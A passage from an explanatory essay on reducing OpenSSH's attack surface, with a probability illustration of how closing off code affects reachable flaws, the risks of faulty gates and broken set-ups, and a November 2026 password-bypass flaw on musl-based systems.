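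Brown and colleagues used better measures of the fragments in their 2023 comparison and mostly found little change, except in the fragments' locations. In 109 of 136 debloated programs, no fragment was still at its original address, so an attack of this kind written for the original program would fail until the attacker adapted it.

*The Used, the Bloated, and the Vulnerable* (2021), a case study of an industrial application, cites evidence from Gkortzis and colleagues that larger codebases are more likely to contain vulnerabilities. Closing off a fifth of the exposed code should therefore help on average, but that figure doesn't measure how much it would help a particular program.

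### An illustration with ten flaws

These numbers are illustrative, not an estimate for OpenSSH. Suppose a server has unknown flaws in the code that strangers can reach, and each flaw is equally likely to be anywhere in that code. If new checks close off a fifth of that code, each flaw has a 20% chance of becoming unreachable.

If there are ten flaws, two should become unreachable on average, and there is an 89% chance that at least one does. The chance that all ten do, leaving a stranger with nothing to exploit, is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

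How much it helps to put a fifth of the code out of reach depends on the attacker. An attacker who already has a working attack on one flaw has a one-in-five chance of losing it. An attacker still looking for a first flaw is barely affected, because there are a fifth fewer flaws to find but also a fifth less code to search. Defenders benefit more clearly, since they have about eight flaws to find and fix for every ten they had before.

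Real flaws tend to cluster, though. A programmer who misunderstands a data format may make the same mistake several times in one parser. If all ten flaws were in a single small parser, the average number closed off would still be two, but there would be a 20% chance of closing off all ten and an 80% chance of closing off none.

Flaws may also be more or less common in the closed-off code than elsewhere. In the Minimalist experiment, the removed code held about twice its share of known vulnerabilities. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) gives evidence of the opposite. A stack trace lists the functions that were active at a given moment, such as when a program crashed. In a trial on Windows 8, a method based on these traces selected 48.4% of the program files, which contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities were about a tenth as common in the remaining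 files as in all the files together.

The table applies these two results to the ten flaws.

| Assumption about the closed-off fifth | Chance that a given flaw becomes unreachable | Average number out of ten | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It resembles the files that the Windows method left out | 2% | 0.2 | 18% |
| Flaws lie evenly throughout the code | 20% | 2 | 89% |
| It resembles the code that Minimalist removed | 42% | 4.2 | Over 99% |

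The best case is about 20 times as good as the worst, although both put the same amount of code out of reach. Even in the best case, the chance of closing off all ten flaws is about one in 6,000.

It isn't obvious which row suits code that nobody needs. Known vulnerabilities partly reflect where people have looked, and few people look at features that few people use, so such code may have more undiscovered flaws than the Windows figures suggest. The ML-DSA-44 code was new, and few people had run it, which makes undiscovered mistakes more likely. But if much of it came from Libcrux, whose code is partly proven, it may have had fewer mistakes than most new code.

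### Mistakes in the gates

A gate can be faulty. In OpenSSH's first repair, a client could get past the gate by misdescribing its key. This fault didn't make the program easier to attack than the previous version, in which strangers could already reach the same code. But it could still do harm, because an administrator who believes that strangers can't reach an algorithm may be slower to install a patch for it.

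A memory error in the gate would be worse, because all data from strangers passes through it. The best protection is to keep gates short. If a 45-line gate stood in front of 4,500 lines of code, and mistakes were equally common per line in both, the gate would add one mistake for every hundred it closed off. Few precautions have a ratio that good, but the benefit depends on the gate working.

### Set-ups that stop working

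Stricter checks can also stop people from doing things they could do before. The accountancy firm may have an old scanner that sends documents to the server and supports only one outdated key type. If a new release stopped accepting that key type by default, the scanner could no longer send documents, and the staff might not know why.

This is a real drawback, but a well-designed gate makes it reversible. When the gate follows the server's allow list, the administrator can add the scanner's key type to that list and carry on, whereas restoring deleted code means installing a different build. The firm would knowingly accept the extra exposure, and firms without such a scanner would keep the protection. It helps if the program's error message names the setting to change.

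Because administrators can turn disabled code back on, one in a hurry may permit every old key type just to get a scanner working, which exposes more code than the scanner needs.

### Code that has to stay open

Access controls can't protect the code that enforces them, because that code has to process data from users it hasn't yet approved. A serious flaw revealed in November shows how much this matters.

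OpenSSH's maintainers released version 10.6p2 on 5 November 2026 to guard against a password bypass, according to ITmedia. Linuxiac describes the vulnerability as critical. It affected Linux systems that use musl, a compact version of the basic library most Linux programs depend on, and that check passwords without PAM, a widely used login framework. Root.cz gives Alpine Linux as an example. Systems that use glibc, the more common library, were not at risk.

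The underlying cause was outside OpenSSH, but attackers could exploit it through sshd, so the maintainers added a workaround there. On a server whose users log in with passwords, no gate could have kept strangers from reaching the password check. Privilege separation wouldn't have helped much either, because the server would have treated the attacker as a legitimate user.

The emergency advice, however, was a form of attack surface reduction. Root.cz reports that operators of affected systems were advised to turn off password logins at once. A firm whose staff all use keys could have done that years earlier, which would have protected its server from the fault before anyone at the firm knew about it. If the outside bookkeeper could log in only with a password, the firm would have had to lock the bookkeeper out or stay exposed until it installed the new version.

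So the same password check exposed one firm needlessly but was essential to another. The second firm could not use Flake's "one thing that reliably works" and depended on a quick repair. The maintainers released the workaround the day after they learned of the problem. They published quickly partly because AI agents had recently rediscovered other flaws within hours, which means that long secrecy helps attackers more than defenders.
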